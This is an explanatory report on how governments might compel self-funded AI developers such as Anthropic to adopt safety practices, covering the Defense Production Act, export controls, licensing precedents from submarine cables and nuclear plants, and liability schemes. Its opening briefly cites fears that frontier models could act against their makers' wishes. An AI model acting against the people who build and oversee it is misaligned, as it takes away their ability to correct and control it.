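# Legal and Economic Levers for Imposing Safety Requirements on Self-Funded AI Developers

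## Self-funded AI developers and the means governments have of compelling them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the best that exist at the time, and few companies can afford to build one. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that there are five to ten such firms in the United States and that a system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some people, including some who build these models, fear that criminals will use them to attack computer networks, that someone will use one to make a biological weapon, or that the models will act against their makers' wishes.

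Governments commonly influence research by funding it and attaching rules to the money. That works on a university laboratory that would close without its grants, but it works badly on a self-funded developer, meaning a company that pays for its AI research from private investment and sales. A government that wants such a company to adopt safety practices has to find something else the company needs.

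### What a developer lives on

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, disclosed its finances on 26 October 2026, when it filed an S-1, the form US companies file before first selling shares to the public. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times the figure for the same months of 2025 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Its net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. The operating loss was $693 million, and operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash. A week later Anthropic added its third-quarter results, which brought revenue for nine months to $33.2 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a profile on the investor-data site Sacra.

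Anthropic has plenty of private money. Sacra puts the total it has raised at about $125 billion, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts it at $141 billion, with $131 billion still on hand.

Public contracts are small beside these sums. Government agencies supply less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to a draft prospectus seen by Reuters and cited in International Business Times's *Anthropic Says Government Tensions Could Hurt Its Business* (2026). Sacra's figures imply sales of about $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, of which 1% would be about $350 million. Not every AI developer depends so little on government customers. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) contrasts Anthropic with SpaceX, a rocket company that also develops AI, which told investors that good relations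 with US agencies were critical to its business.

Anthropic depends most heavily on compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. By November 2026 it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, Sacra reports, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months of the end of September. Google, which owns a stake in Anthropic and sells a rival model, is to host at least $121 billion of that computing. Commitments on this scale also tie the company to the capital markets, because the $131 billion it has in hand would cover less than two years of payments at the current rate if sales stopped.

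Anthropic also depends on its customers. Five of them supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and nearly half of all revenue passes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan. A government that could not influence Anthropic directly might do so by putting pressure on those three companies. Anthropic depends on its staff as well, who numbered only 5,300 at the end of September. Many of them joined because of the company's stated mission of safety and could find work elsewhere within days.

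A developer also needs a country where courts enforce trade secrets, supply contracts and shareholders' rights. Trade secret protection matters because a developer's most valuable asset is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model. The same courts can restrain the government, which is why Anthropic could sue in 2026 over its dispute with the Pentagon.

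### Safety requirements and levers

Safety requirements include testing a model before release, protecting its weights, reporting incidents, accepting outside audits and delaying a release. Their costs vary enormously. Reporting incidents takes a few employees' time, while a delay costs the developer whatever the new model would have earned, although the old one continues to sell. Stricter customer screening could be more expensive than it sounds. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found breaking its rules, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over nine months.

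Many of the duties make more sense for a company than for a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should cover any developer whose yearly spending on AI research passes some threshold, because a threshold based on the computing used to train each model can miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold that California legislators proposed that year. Some risks, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system or leaking a secret training method, are also not tied to any one model. Regulating the company also suits the study of compulsion, since the company decides whether to obey.

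A lever is a legal or economic power a government can use to change what a company does. The four kinds are command, permission, purchase and price.

A command tells the company to do something. The best-known American example is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that presidents have used to make firms fill government-backed orders before other orders and hand over information about their industry. A requirement to build a way for the police to read users' messages is also a command.

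Governments can also require a company to get an official's permission before it acts, and the official can attach conditions. Licences to operate a telephone network or a nuclear plant work this way, as do export licences. Under American export rules, even showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum written before 2025, points out that these rules generally do not cover software that its maker has already published without restriction. A company that keeps its weights secret and sells access is therefore more exposed to export controls than one that gives its weights away.

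Through purchase, the government can write safety terms into its contracts, refuse to buy from a supplier, or bar that supplier from its contractors' work too. Price covers fines, taxes and liability for damage, all of which let a company misbehave if it pays. Liability is limited because nobody can collect more than a company and its insurers have. Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

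The four kinds of lever overlap in practice. *Existing Authorities* describes how a president might use the Defense Production Act to allocate scarce chips only to firms that meet licensing requirements, which would turn a power of command into a system of permission. The memorandum calls this unlikely, and no president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. It also says that a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need a new law. Voluntary promises are not among the four kinds. A company usually keeps a promise because it expects the government to use one of the levers otherwise, or because it already intended to do what it promised.

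### Comply, defy or leave

A company subject to a safety rule can comply, defy the rule, or leave the jurisdiction. Complying costs C and leaving costs R. Defying the rule has an expected cost of pL, where L is the size of the penalty and p is the probability that the government imposes it and the courts uphold it. A company that cares only about money picks the cheapest option, so a lever should work on it if C is less than both pL and R.

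Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year, complying would cost it $500 million, leaving would cost it several billion, and p is one half for every threat.

| Threat | Loss if imposed (L) | Expected loss (pL) | Complying is cheaper if p is above | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed fine | $1 million | $0.5 million | no value of p | Defy |
| Loss of a government contract | $200 million | $100 million | no value of p | Defy |
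| Fine of 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | $750 million | 33% | Comply |
| 19-day halt to all sales | about $2.6 billion | about $1.3 billion | 19% | Comply |

Better enforcement cannot make the fixed fine or the lost contract effective, because even if the penalty were certain, the loss (L) would be smaller than the cost of complying (C). The fixed fine could still work if a regulator may charge it for each violation. At a 50% chance of the penalty, a thousand violations at $1 million each would bring the expected loss to $500 million, which equals the cost of complying.

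The table counts lost revenue as lost money. This is roughly fair for the halt, because a supplier barred from selling must still pay for its data centres, and Anthropic's commitments show how large that bill can be. It overstates the loss from the contract, because a supplier that loses one customer can sell the computing capacity to another.

Now suppose that leaving costs only $400 million. The company still ignores the small fine and the lost contract, but it responds to the turnover fine and the halt by moving out. In general, a company leaves only when R is smaller than both C and pL. Raising the penalty can therefore drive out only companies for which moving costs less than complying.

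R depends on where the rule applies. If the rule covers everyone who sells in a country, a company can't avoid it by moving its head office and would have to stop selling there. A company that earns a tenth of its $50 billion annual revenue in that country would lose $5 billion a year by leaving.

A halt to sales would also cut off the businesses, hospitals and public offices that rely on the model, and might send customers to a foreign rival. Managers who know this will doubt that officials would order one. If they put the chance of a halt at 15%, the expected loss falls to about $390 million and defiance becomes cheaper than complying. The smaller fine on turnover still deters them, because they still put its chance at one half. The harshest penalty can therefore easily fail because the firm doubts it will be imposed. A credible threat is one that the firm believes will be carried out,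 will survive in court and will cost more than complying.

Governments sometimes use these powers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for all customers, as Business Standard reported in *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The timing added to the pressure because Anthropic was preparing its share sale, and a few weeks without a product costs a company much more when investors are about to set a price on it. Semafor reported that Anthropic staff hurried to Washington that week to deal with officials.

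### What the arithmetic misses

Damage to a company's reputation can make the threat of losing a government contract matter even when the contract is small. Anthropic warned investors that government measures against it could put off commercial customers and partners, however small its public-sector business. In the invented case, the $200 million contract starts to matter once the total loss, L, reaches $1 billion, so the dispute would have to cost the company another $800 million, or 1.6% of its yearly sales. That is plausible if large customers get nervous. A ban on contractors using the product could cause that loss much faster than losing the contract would.

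Staff opinion can push a developer to resist a government's demands or to accept them. Semafor judged that most of Anthropic's fights with the White House had helped its standing with the engineers it wants to recruit, who liked seeing it resist the use of its models in autonomous weapons. Anthropic also told investors that employees might leave if they felt it was not living up to its values. For a company with such a workforce, giving in to a demand that looks unsafe does more harm than the accounts suggest, and accepting a safety requirement probably does less.

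The test also ignores future dealings between companies and governments. A firm may obey an inexpensive rule to keep an official's goodwill, or fight it to discourage the next one. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026), quoting the news site Axios, reports that Anthropic told investors it could be "disproportionately or selectively targeted" for its positions on AI safety. A company that expects punishment whether or not it complies has less reason to comply.

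Finally, some managers want the rule. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favour of slowing development of the most advanced models only weeks before the company filed to sell shares, according to PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Outside shareholders could do little to overrule such a view, because the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a single share and a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

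Even so, Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. One reason is that a company that slows down alone loses sales to its rivals. Suppose that a delay costs the invented company $500 million directly and another $1 billion because rivals take 2% of its sales. C is then $1.5 billion, more than the expected loss from the 19-day halt, so the company defies a threat that would otherwise have worked. If every rival must delay too, most of the extra $1 billion loss disappears, and managers who wanted to slow down can afford to.

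## Production orders and seizures, 1917–2022

The federal government used its power over private companies most forcefully during the First World War, when it took over the country's railways and then its telephone and telegraph networks. It had returned them all by March 1920. Since then, presidents have mostly left owners in control of their companies and told them which customers' orders to fill first.

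### Railways and telephones

In the winter of 1917, loaded freight cars were backed up for miles outside the Atlantic ports. The railways had little money for new equipment because federal regulators had refused many of their requests for rate increases, and antitrust law discouraged them from pooling cars and routes. President Woodrow Wilson took possession of the railways on 28 December under a clause in a 1916 army funding law. His Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, ran them as one system.

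The Federal Control Act of March 1918 guaranteed each railway a yearly payment equal to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. Those had been fairly good years, so shareholders kept a good income while the Treasury carried the risk of rising wages and fuel prices. The Treasury lost more than $1 billion in 26 months. Congress had always meant the takeover to end soon after the war. McAdoo asked for five more years and the rail unions wanted permanent public ownership, but shippers were complaining about rates and service, and Congress rejected both proposals. The owners got their railways back on 1 March 1920, with another six months of guaranteed income.

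The telephone and telegraph takeover began with a labour dispute. Western Union, the largest telegraph company, refused to employ union members, and telegraph operators threatened to strike. Congress authorised a takeover in July 1918, and Postmaster General Albert Burleson took control of both systems at the end of the month. His contract with AT&T, which owned most of the telephone system, covered its interest payments and its usual dividend of $8 a share. Burleson also raised telephone charges over the objections of state regulators, and the Supreme Court upheld his power to do so in 1919. He removed Clarence Mackay, who ran a rival telegraph company, for resisting his orders. The higher charges and a strike by telephone operators in New England made the takeover unpopular. Congress ended it on 31 July 1919, after the fighting was over.

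Most owners had little reason to resist, because the government paid them well and bore the losses. Running an AI developer this way would be harder than running railroads or telephone networks, which rely on fixed tracks and lines, because AI researchers can resign.

### The steel seizure of 1952

On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills, though no statute authorized the seizure. The steelworkers' union had called a strike for the next day after the steel companies rejected a settlement recommended by a federal wage board. Sawyer told the company presidents to keep running the mills for the government. They obeyed under protest and sued.

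Truman could instead have asked a court to postpone the strike for 80 days under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947. A 1950 law also let him requisition property, but the government's lawyers argued that its procedure was too slow for the crisis. Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants to stop strikes when it wrote the Taft-Hartley Act, but decided against it.

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three on 2 June 1952, less than eight weeks after the seizure. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that neither supported this order. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, dissenting, thought the emergency and the defence programmes Congress had already approved were enough to justify the seizure. The workers then went on strike for 53 days.

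Judges now rely less on Black's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts into three categories according to what Congress had done:

- **Congress has authorised the act.** The president's power is at its greatest, and a challenger will usually lose.
- **Congress has been silent.** The president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends on events as much as on legal theory.
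- **Congress has opposed the act, openly or by implication.** The president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and the act survives only if the Constitution gives the president a power that Congress cannot take away.

Justice Jackson put the 1952 steel seizure in the last of his three categories, presidential action that conflicts with the will of Congress. An order's category affects the chance that a court would uphold it, which matters if a president threatens an AI developer with one. A president who cites a statute starts from the strongest position, so the developer's lawyers would try to show that the statute does not cover the order.

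### The Defense Production Act, title by title

A president would most likely cite the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950. It originally had seven titles. Congress renewed only three in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending.

| Title | Power granted | Position on 5 December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Put defence orders first; allocate materials, services and facilities | In force |
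| II | Requisition property | Lapsed in 1953 |
| III | Lend, subsidise and buy in order to expand production | In force |
| IV | Set price and wage ceilings | Lapsed in 1953 |
| V | Settle labour disputes | Lapsed in 1953 |
| VI | Control consumer and property loans | Lapsed in 1953 |
| VII | Demand information; approve voluntary agreements; protect firms that comply | In force |

Without Title II, a president could not use the Act to confiscate a developer's model weights or data centres. A president who tried would be in much the same position as Truman, and arguably a worse one, because Congress once granted the power and then let it lapse. The Selective Service Act of 1948 still gives the president a narrower power to seize a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces.

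Title III of the Defense Production Act provides funding. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Act since the 2020 fiscal year, including $10 billion for the pandemic in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Presidents have spent Title III money on munitions, minerals and clean energy, and in October 2026 the Trump administration announced plans to use the Act's funding to raise fuel output, CBS News reported in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026). The government could attach safety terms to such payments, but a self-funded developer can turn them down. The fund may normally carry over only $750 million from one year to the next, about 1% of what Anthropic must pay for computing in the twelve months after September 2026.

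Section 705, in Title VII, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The Commerce Department has mostly used it for surveys of particular industries, including one on artificial intelligence in 1994, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. President George H. W. Bush complained in 1992 that such peacetime surveys intruded on business owners, but he signed the act's renewal. A demand for test results that a developer already holds fits the section fairly well. It is much less clear that officials could use the section to make a developer run tests it had not planned.

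Section 708 lets the president approve a voluntary agreement among companies, and gives anyone who keeps to it a defence against civil and criminal antitrust suits. Without that defence, rival developers who agreed to delay their models together might be breaking antitrust law. *Existing Authorities* suggests using section 708 for shared safety standards or an agreed pace for larger training runs. This would remove much of the risk of losing customers to rivals during a delay, but nobody has to join, and a company that stayed out could take the others' customers.

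### Whether the Act is still in force

The Defense Production Act is in force in early December 2026, but most of it expires on 11 December. Congress has always given it an end date and, by Taxpayers for Common Sense's count, has renewed it at least 53 times. It lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. A defence bill then moved its expiry from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. Section 2004 of a stopgap spending bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), set the current expiry date. The president signed that bill on 2 September, after votes of 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026).

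*Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, explains that if the Act lapsed, companies would still have to fill orders they had already received under it. Section 708 and the protection for firms that comply would also remain in force, because they have no end date. During the lapse of 1990–91, which overlapped with the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush used the Selective Service Act to keep military orders moving. In a future lapse, the government could use that law for a new safety order to an AI developer only if the armed forces were buying something.

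In April 2026 the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 to approve a bill that would extend the Act to September 2031 and limit the power to prioritize orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. At present the president needs only to consider an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The change might not restrain a determined president, who can declare a national emergency without asking Congress. The bill had no Senate counterpart in August, according to the Congressional Research Service.

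### How a rated order works

An order that takes priority under Title I is called a rated order. The Defense Department places roughly 300,000 of them in an ordinary year, so defence suppliers treat them as routine. The steps below follow the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2016), which the Commerce Department revised in 2024.

1. The secretary of defense, energy or homeland security decides that a programme is necessary or appropriate for national defence.
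2. An agency with authority from the Commerce Department places an order for that programme. A company that receives a rated order must pass the rating on to its own suppliers.
3. The order carries a rating, a code for the programme, a signature and a delivery date. "As soon as possible" does not count as a date.
4. The company accepts or rejects the order. If it accepts, it must rearrange its other work to deliver on time, and it may not charge more than it would charge an ordinary customer.

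Orders rated DO take priority over unrated orders, and orders rated DX take priority over both. Suppose a data-centre company has promised all 10,000 of its chips to an AI developer for March, and the Department of Homeland Security then places a DO order for 4,000 of them to search for flaws in the software that runs power grids. The company cannot use its unrated contract with the developer as a reason to refuse. If it had already accepted a DO order for 7,000 chips, it would have to reject the March date and offer the earliest date it could manage. A DX order for the same 4,000 chips would take priority over the earlier DO order.

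A company may also refuse an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. The second exception could matter a great deal for AI, because a developer that sells access to a model might argue that it does not supply the weights, or a version with different safeguards. That argument gained practical relevance in 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic.

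Wilful disobedience carries a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial, but few executives will risk prison to serve another customer first, and the government can also ask a court for an injunction. Complying usually costs little because the government pays the normal price. The customers who have to wait bear most of the harm, and section 707 prevents them from collecting damages for delays that result from compliance. The protection is broad. In 1976 an appeals court overturned a $24.5 million award to Eastern Air Lines for jets that McDonnell Douglas had delivered late during the Vietnam War, partly because the government had pressed the manufacturer, often informally, to put military work first.

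The Act excludes employment contracts from the priority power, so a president can order a developer to do a job but cannot use the Act to make its engineers stay and do it.

### The power to allocate

Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as the president considers necessary or appropriate for national defence. An allocation order controls who gets a resource, whether or not the government is buying anything. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) set out procedures for these orders. Officials can make a company reserve capacity for rated orders, cap how much of a resource goes to a particular use, or issue a directive requiring someone to act or refrain from acting. In principle, a cap could limit how many chips a cloud company devotes to one training run.

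The president may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to ordinary buyers. The Congressional Research Service describes these findings as a condition on all of Title I. However, *Priority in contracts and orders* in the U.S. Code requires them only for control of the civilian market, so an ordinary rated order does not need them.

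In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used the allocation power to keep scarce masks and gloves in the country, contrary to the claim in *Existing Authorities* that officials have not used it since the Cold War. Customs officers held export shipments while FEMA decided whether to release them, buy them or send them to American users.

### Masks, ventilators and vaccines

On 18 March 2020, President Donald Trump made the findings required to use the Defense Production Act for protective equipment and ventilators, and gave the health secretary power over their distribution. Nine days later he directed the secretary to use the Act to make General Motors build ventilators. The company was already working on them with Ventec, a small ventilator maker. In April it received a rated contract worth $489.4 million for 30,000 machines, about $16,300 each, and it delivered them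 by the beginning of September. The order probably helped with suppliers, but it did not force an unwilling company to make ventilators.

The dispute with 3M, the largest American maker of N95 masks, was a harder test of the government's power. In early April the administration asked 3M to send more masks from its foreign factories to the United States and to stop exporting to Canada and Latin America. 3M agreed to the imports but publicly objected to the export ban, warning that other countries would retaliate and leave Americans with fewer masks. Within days they agreed that 3M would import 166.5 million masks over three months, mainly from China, and keep supplying Canada and Latin America. The government got most of what it wanted even though 3M depended on it for very little revenue, but 3M had some bargaining power because its foreign factories were outside American control.

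The government also paid for new capacity. The Defense Department awarded $133 million under Title III for N95 production in April 2020 and $138 million for the vaccine supply chain in May, according to *Existing Authorities*. Officials also put priority ratings on orders for vaccine ingredients and equipment. The ratings helped vaccine makers but hurt patients who needed other drugs. In December 2020, Horizon Therapeutics ran short of Tepezza, a drug for a disease that can damage eyesight, because its contract manufacturer had to make vaccines first.

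### Can a production law order a firm to hold back?

When the Biden administration used section 705 of the Defense Production Act to require reports from AI developers in 2023, critics objected that the Act was about production, not restriction. If they are right, a president could use it to make a developer supply a model but not delay one.

The objection is generally wrong. Every rated order delays someone else's order, as it did for Horizon's patients. FEMA's order stopped companies from exporting goods they already had, and section 102 of the Act forbids hoarding materials that the president has designated as scarce. Under the regulations, "national defense" includes not only weapons but also protecting critical infrastructure, which covers computer systems, and preparing for disasters that people cause. A model that can break into power companies' networks could easily fall within that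 definition. *Existing Authorities* calls the objection legally dubious and describes how officials might order developers that do not meet licensing requirements to put other work ahead of dangerous models.

A narrower version of the objection is much stronger. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, accept that the Act's terms are broad but argue that compelled vetting of a model does not fit neatly into any of its powers, especially when the model has little connection to a specific defence programme. They regard Title VII as a set of aids for administering the Act, too weak to support a system of regulation. The history of Title I also supports their view, because in 1953 Congress kept the priority and allocation powers for defence production but generally ended their use in the civilian market, except in severe shortages. A developer's lawyers would add that the Supreme Court,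 in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance.

The restrictions that presidents have imposed under Title I all freed scarce goods or factory time for a more urgent use. An order delaying the release of a finished model would free some of the chips that would have served its customers, but that would not be the order's purpose, and the model itself is not scarce because its maker can copy it at almost no cost. A court could well decide that such an order was really safety regulation. Rated orders for computing time to test models would be much easier to defend, since the government would be buying a service that cloud companies already sell. An order giving scarce chips first to developers who accept outside audits would fall somewhere between the two. The words "upon such conditions"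 support it, but the president would have to show a real shortage that affected national defence, and the order would lose its justification once chips became plentiful.

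## Licences for private networks and nuclear plants, 1921–2022

A government that licenses an activity can make demands of a company without proving a shortage or a defence purpose each time. The company cannot start until an official agrees, and delay hurts it more than the government, so officials can impose conditions in the licence. American officials have done this with submarine cables for a century, although their first attempt failed in court.

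### The cable off Miami

In 1920 the telegraph company Western Union was working with a British firm, the Western Telegraph Company, to connect Florida with Brazil by cable. Western Union would lay the cable from Miami to Barbados, and the British firm would cover the rest of the route. The British firm had a monopoly in Brazil that kept American companies from running their own cables there. That July, Secretary of State Bainbridge Colby told President Wilson that Americans had complained that the firm delayed their messages and revealed the contents.

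The cable ship *Colonia* sailed for Miami without a landing permit. The Navy sent four destroyers to stop it, according to *Colonia vs the U.S. Navy*, an account by the British telegraph museum PK Porthcurno. On 6 August the captain learned that the Navy had authority to use force, and he anchored outside American waters. The Navy had no power over the open sea, so Western Union laid the rest of the cable there and left the end on a buoy a little over three nautical miles from the beach.

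Western Union then tried to avoid the landing by splicing the new cable into one of its three existing lines between Key West and Cuba. The government sued to stop it and lost. In *United States v. Western Union Telegraph Co.* (1921), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that the power to permit or forbid cables belonged to Congress. Presidents had sometimes granted permits, but companies had also landed cables without them, and the judges thought this practice too inconsistent to give the president that power.

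Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes told a House committee that the company's litigation had created an emergency, according to a New Zealand newspaper report, Dominion's *Foreign Cables* (1921). Congress then passed the *Act of May 27, 1921*, usually called the Cable Landing License Act, which forbids anyone to land or operate a cable to a foreign country without a written licence from the president. The president may refuse or revoke a licence, after a hearing, to promote national security or to win landing rights for American companies abroad. Courts can order the removal of an unlicensed cable, and anyone who knowingly lands one risks a $5,000 fine and a year in prison.

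The museum credits the courts with getting the cable ashore, but Western Union's victory did not settle the matter. In the U.S. Department of State's 1922 telegram *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Harvey)*, Hughes explained that the licence still depended on the British firm's promise to give up its South American monopolies, and that only Argentina's consent was missing. The licence requirement gave Washington influence over a foreign company it could not command.

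### From landing rights to security agreements

Since 1954 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has issued cable licences on the president's behalf. The 1921 Act mentions licence terms only to secure fair rates and service, but it allows the government to refuse or revoke a licence on security grounds. The power to refuse has been enough to get companies to accept security requirements. The Justice, Defense and Homeland Security departments ask the FCC to hold an application until the company signs an agreement with them, and the FCC then makes the agreement a condition of the licence.

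In 2003 a company owned by the government of Singapore wanted to buy 61.5% of Global Crossing, a bankrupt network operator, for $250 million. The FCC attached an agreement to its decision on the sale. It required Global Crossing to keep its domestic network equipment and customer records in the United States, and to route domestic traffic through an American facility where police with a warrant could intercept it. Global Crossing also needed consent from the Justice Department or an American court before giving customer data to a foreign government.

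Google accepted stricter terms in 2021. With Facebook and a Hong Kong company, it had backed a 12,800-kilometre cable called the Pacific Light Cable Network, which would have been the first direct link between the United States and Hong Kong. The departments opposed that link in June 2020 because the Hong Kong company belonged to a large Chinese telecoms group. They would accept branches to Taiwan and the Philippines if Google and Facebook signed agreements, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Team Telecom Recommends that the FCC Deny Pacific Light Cable Network*. Google and its cable subsidiary signed in December 2021. The main terms, from the U.S. Department of Justice's *National Security Agreement*, are:

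- The subsidiary must be able to cut traffic to and from the United States within 24 hours of notice.
- Control centres that can manage the American equipment must be in the United States, and only staff who have passed background checks may run them.
- The departments approve the main equipment, the suppliers and the people with access, and can object to changes.
- The subsidiary reports security incidents within 48 hours and sends a fuller account within 15 days.
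- Officials may visit on 48 hours' notice. Once a year they may demand an outside audit, which the subsidiary pays for, by a firm they have approved.

Google accepted incident reporting, outside audits and limits on who can reach sensitive systems, although no statute listed these requirements. If its subsidiary breached the terms, it could lose its licence and its eligibility for government contracts. The subsidiary also conceded in advance that any breach would do the country irreparable injury, which makes it much easier for the government to get an injunction. Proposals for AI safety rules often include the same three requirements.

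The applicant had little choice by then but to accept the audits and background checks. Data Center Dynamics' *White House's Team Telecom recommends FCC block US-Hong Kong cable* reported that the cable was mostly in the water when the departments objected. An unlicensed cable to the United States is nearly worthless, and the checks cost little by comparison. The threat of revocation was also real. In October 2021 the FCC revoked the American operating authority of China Telecom, a Chinese state-owned carrier, partly for breaking promises in an earlier security agreement.

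### Reactors and the two-step permit

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a virtual monopoly on nuclear technology, under a new Atomic Energy Commission. Congress opened the field to private companies in 1954. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes this mainly to officials' fear that Britain or the Soviet Union would build a civilian industry first. Utilities would pay to build and run the plants, but the government kept ownership of the fuel and lent it to them, so it controlled a supply that every reactor needed.

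A utility needed a construction permit, which it got if its plans gave "reasonable assurance" of safety, and then a licence to load fuel, which it got once the finished plant met every requirement. A panel of outside experts reviewed applications alongside the commission's staff. The two steps let building start while researchers worked on unsolved safety problems, but a company could spend a fortune on a plant before the final decision.

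In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to the Atomic Energy Commission to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The commission's expert panel reported privately that there was not enough information to show the reactor would be safe there. The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that the group had already spent $8 million and that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. In August the commission granted a conditional permit by three votes to one. Its duty to promote nuclear power had evidently affected its judgment of the risks. Congress responded in 1957 by requiring public hearings and publication of the panel's reports. The reactor partly melted down in 1966 but did not harm the public.

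The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety regulation in 1975 and later offered utilities a single combined licence, which meant that more of the argument took place before construction. The NRC has also closed a working plant. In 1987 it shut Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania for two years because control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.

### The Price-Anderson bargain

Utilities also bargained with the government. Private insurers offered $60 million of cover per reactor, more than any other American industry could get but far less than a serious accident might cost. General Electric told Congress in 1957 that it would stop work on a plant near Chicago unless the government provided more. The chairman of Consolidated Edison, New York's power company, said it would finish its plant but not load the fuel without more cover. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that August,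 adding $500 million of government cover. Walker and Wellock say the figure was rather arbitrary and the Act was meant largely to promote nuclear power.

The modern version makes the industry insure itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of cover. Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 large reactors pay up to $165.9 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. Together the layers provide about $16.3 billion, and the owners owe nothing beyond that. In return, they give up most of their legal defences after a severe release, so victims need not prove carelessness. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so victims of an accident that used up both layers could wait nearly seven years for the full sum.

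The shared layer gives every owner a reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country, but the cap on liability weakens that incentive. The Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has cost more than $90 billion in damages to the public, while the American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion. The United States has never had an accident on that scale. Its largest case, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, led to payments of about $71 million.

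### Insurance and liability for AI developers

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar bargain for frontier developers. The developer alone, and nobody else in the supply chain, would be liable for catastrophes and for events that could easily have become catastrophes, even if it had been careful. The law would cap that liability. Insurance would be compulsory, because a company that would go bankrupt at $50 billion has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs $50 billion or $500 billion. Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor their customers and lobby for stricter rules.

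Other proposals focus on liability. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has written a model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), which would treat frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity. The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. It also objects that developers use contracts to pass responsibility to smaller firms, which have little ability to fix the model.

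OpenAI has supported Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which would protect developers from civil suits when someone uses their models to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or to do $1 billion of damage, PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) reported. The developer would have to show that it had not acted intentionally or recklessly, and would have to publish safety reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Almost any developer would publish a report in exchange for that protection, and would then have less reason to spend money on precautions beyond those needed for the report. The Trump administration has since embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects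 this to cause disputes over who pays.

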